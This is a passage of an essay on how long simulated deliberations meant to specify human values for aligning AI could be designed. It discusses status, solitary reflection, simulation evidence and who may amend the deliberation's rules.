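Armstrong also suggests including many different people, since each may notice problems that the others miss. But he admits that social dynamics can go wrong in more ways in a larger group, unless it is carefully designed. Separate small groups reduce this tradeoff, because a hundred people can contribute different concerns without all facing the same social pressure.

His objection remains strong against the claim that following the rules makes a verdict correct by definition. It is weaker if the verdict is treated as evidence that people outside the deliberation can reject. But those people still need to understand what they are judging, which may be difficult after the equivalent of a thousand years of discussion.

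### Status and moral fashion

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) doubts that time to think is the main thing people lack. According to Dai, human morality is in practice a kind of status game, which in most places discourages careful philosophy. People are also easy to manipulate through flattery, hero worship or plausible philosophical arguments, and they overestimate their own competence. Dai concludes that people are currently too flawed to serve as the target for aligning powerful AI.

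Hiding names removes some of the audience for moral display, but people still bring habits they learned in front of an audience. They may also want status for its own sake, and if everyone in a group wants to rank above the others, discussion can't make their wishes compatible.

Removing status could do harm too. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that status and power motivate most people to do anything at all, and that institutions rely on some deference. Gloor, drawing on an earlier comment by Dai, suggests that competition may also keep people from adopting values they couldn't live by in ordinary life. A simulation could run groups with and without visible status and measure the difference, but someone would still have to decide which version to trust.

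Dai has also argued that moral change often comes from unstable and poorly understood social dynamics, with no guarantee that philosophers will gradually converge on the truth. Dai's father, who lived through China's Cultural Revolution, used to warn that another could happen. Dai once thought it crazy to worry about one in the West, but no longer does. Such upheavals may pass while longer trends, such as the rejection of slavery, continue, but an upheaval's values could outlast it if people build them into a powerful AI while it is happening.

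The same could happen inside a long simulated deliberation if the AI took its values from whatever the members believed on the last day. A specification could instead require a conclusion to hold for a long period in several societies isolated from one another. This would screen out a passing fashion in one society, but not a weakness that all people share.

### Reflecting alone

A person who reflects alone has no majority to give in to and no first speaker to copy. Gloor's essay describes such a process. The person lives somewhere comfortable, with an AI adviser that tries to be neutral about values. They can run experiments with near-copies of themselves, for example to learn what they would value if they had read the same philosophers in a different order or grown up in a poorer family. The copies write up what they learned. Eventually, the person states their values or lets a copy they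 trust do so.

Gloor distinguishes the environment, which determines the available options, from the strategy, which is how the person uses them. Both require judgment calls. Years alone could bring loneliness and boredom, which might affect the outcome. Adding other people brings back the wish to impress them, and a person may adopt the values of loved ones out of sympathy. With or without company, someone might get lost in simulated pleasures or accept an argument that merely exploits a quirk of the human mind. The adviser might unintentionally push them in one direction. The copies, who are people with their own wishes, might refuse to take part in the experiments.

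The main weakness of solitary reflection is that nobody else checks it. Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that "self-correction" often comes from other people, because they have different blind spots. Experiments support this, since groups solve many logic puzzles that their members fail to solve alone. Near-copies of the person reflecting are a poor substitute for other people, because they share most of that person's assumptions.

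The evidence from simulations is less favorable to groups. Jang and colleagues had other AI models score how well simulated citizens justified their views, appealed to the common good and showed respect. Citizens who reflected alone scored at least as high as those who debated, so a thoughtful transcript is no evidence that the discussion contributed anything. The result doesn't show that people gain nothing from discussion, because the simulated citizens hardly needed one another to change their minds.

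If an AI that serves everyone had each person reflect alone, it would still need a rule for combining billions of separate conclusions, and people would have had no chance to look for compromises. Solitary reflection works better alongside discussion. Members could argue in groups and then spend time alone. Before giving a final judgment, each could read what a copy of them that reflected alone had concluded, and try to explain any difference. Someone who can say which argument changed their mind has more reason to trust the change than someone who only knows that everyone else agreed.

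### Who may change the rules

All these rules reflect somebody's values. Giving everyone equal time assumes that all members have an equal claim to be heard, and asking for written reasons favors people who write well. Having no rules favors people who talk easily and often, so it isn't neutral either. Designers can at least publish their choices and run the deliberation under several sets of rules written by people who disagree. If the verdict depends on who wrote the rules, they should report that with the verdict.

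The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the Long Reflection, a period in which humanity would think carefully about its future before taking irreversible steps. In a reply to Dai, he points out that moral progress over the past three thousand years had no formal structure, and fears that formalizing the process could make it more likely to get stuck in a trap. This is a good reason not to let one protocol settle humanity's values permanently, but a weaker reason to avoid rules within a single discussion, since courts and parliaments have long used them.

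If the members could amend the rules, they could correct the designers' mistakes. People who have deliberated for years may see that five rounds are too few or that the briefing uses a misleading category. CEV also allows this kind of correction.

A group that has already gone wrong may change the rules to suit itself. Suppose 100 members can expel others by majority vote. A majority of 51 expels the other 49, then 26 of those 51 expel the remaining 25, and so on. After seven votes, only two people are left, although a majority of those present approved every step. Slower changes can have a similar effect. A group might abolish secret ballots in the name of openness, after which fewer people dare to vote to restore them. The members' approval of the new rules is little protection, since it may come from the same pressure.

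Simulation offers some safeguards, though no one has tested them. The program could require several isolated groups to propose the same amendment before it takes effect. It could keep saved copies of the original members, show them what happened under the new rules, and ask whether they would still accept the change. It could also prevent an ordinary majority from changing secret ballots, the right to dissent or the rules on membership.

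But giving the original members a permanent veto would tie the process to their prejudices. A commenter on Dai's essay runs into this problem after suggesting that society commit to the values of people in 2026. The commenter reasons that if nearly everyone later held values that today's people would hate, some destructive ideology had probably taken over. Yet past civilizations that committed to their own values might have locked in the rule that wives must obey their husbands. Another rule would let the original members delay an amendment and demand an explanation, but not block it forever. This would give them time to expose a bad change, though it wouldn't help if the later group had become good at persuading them.
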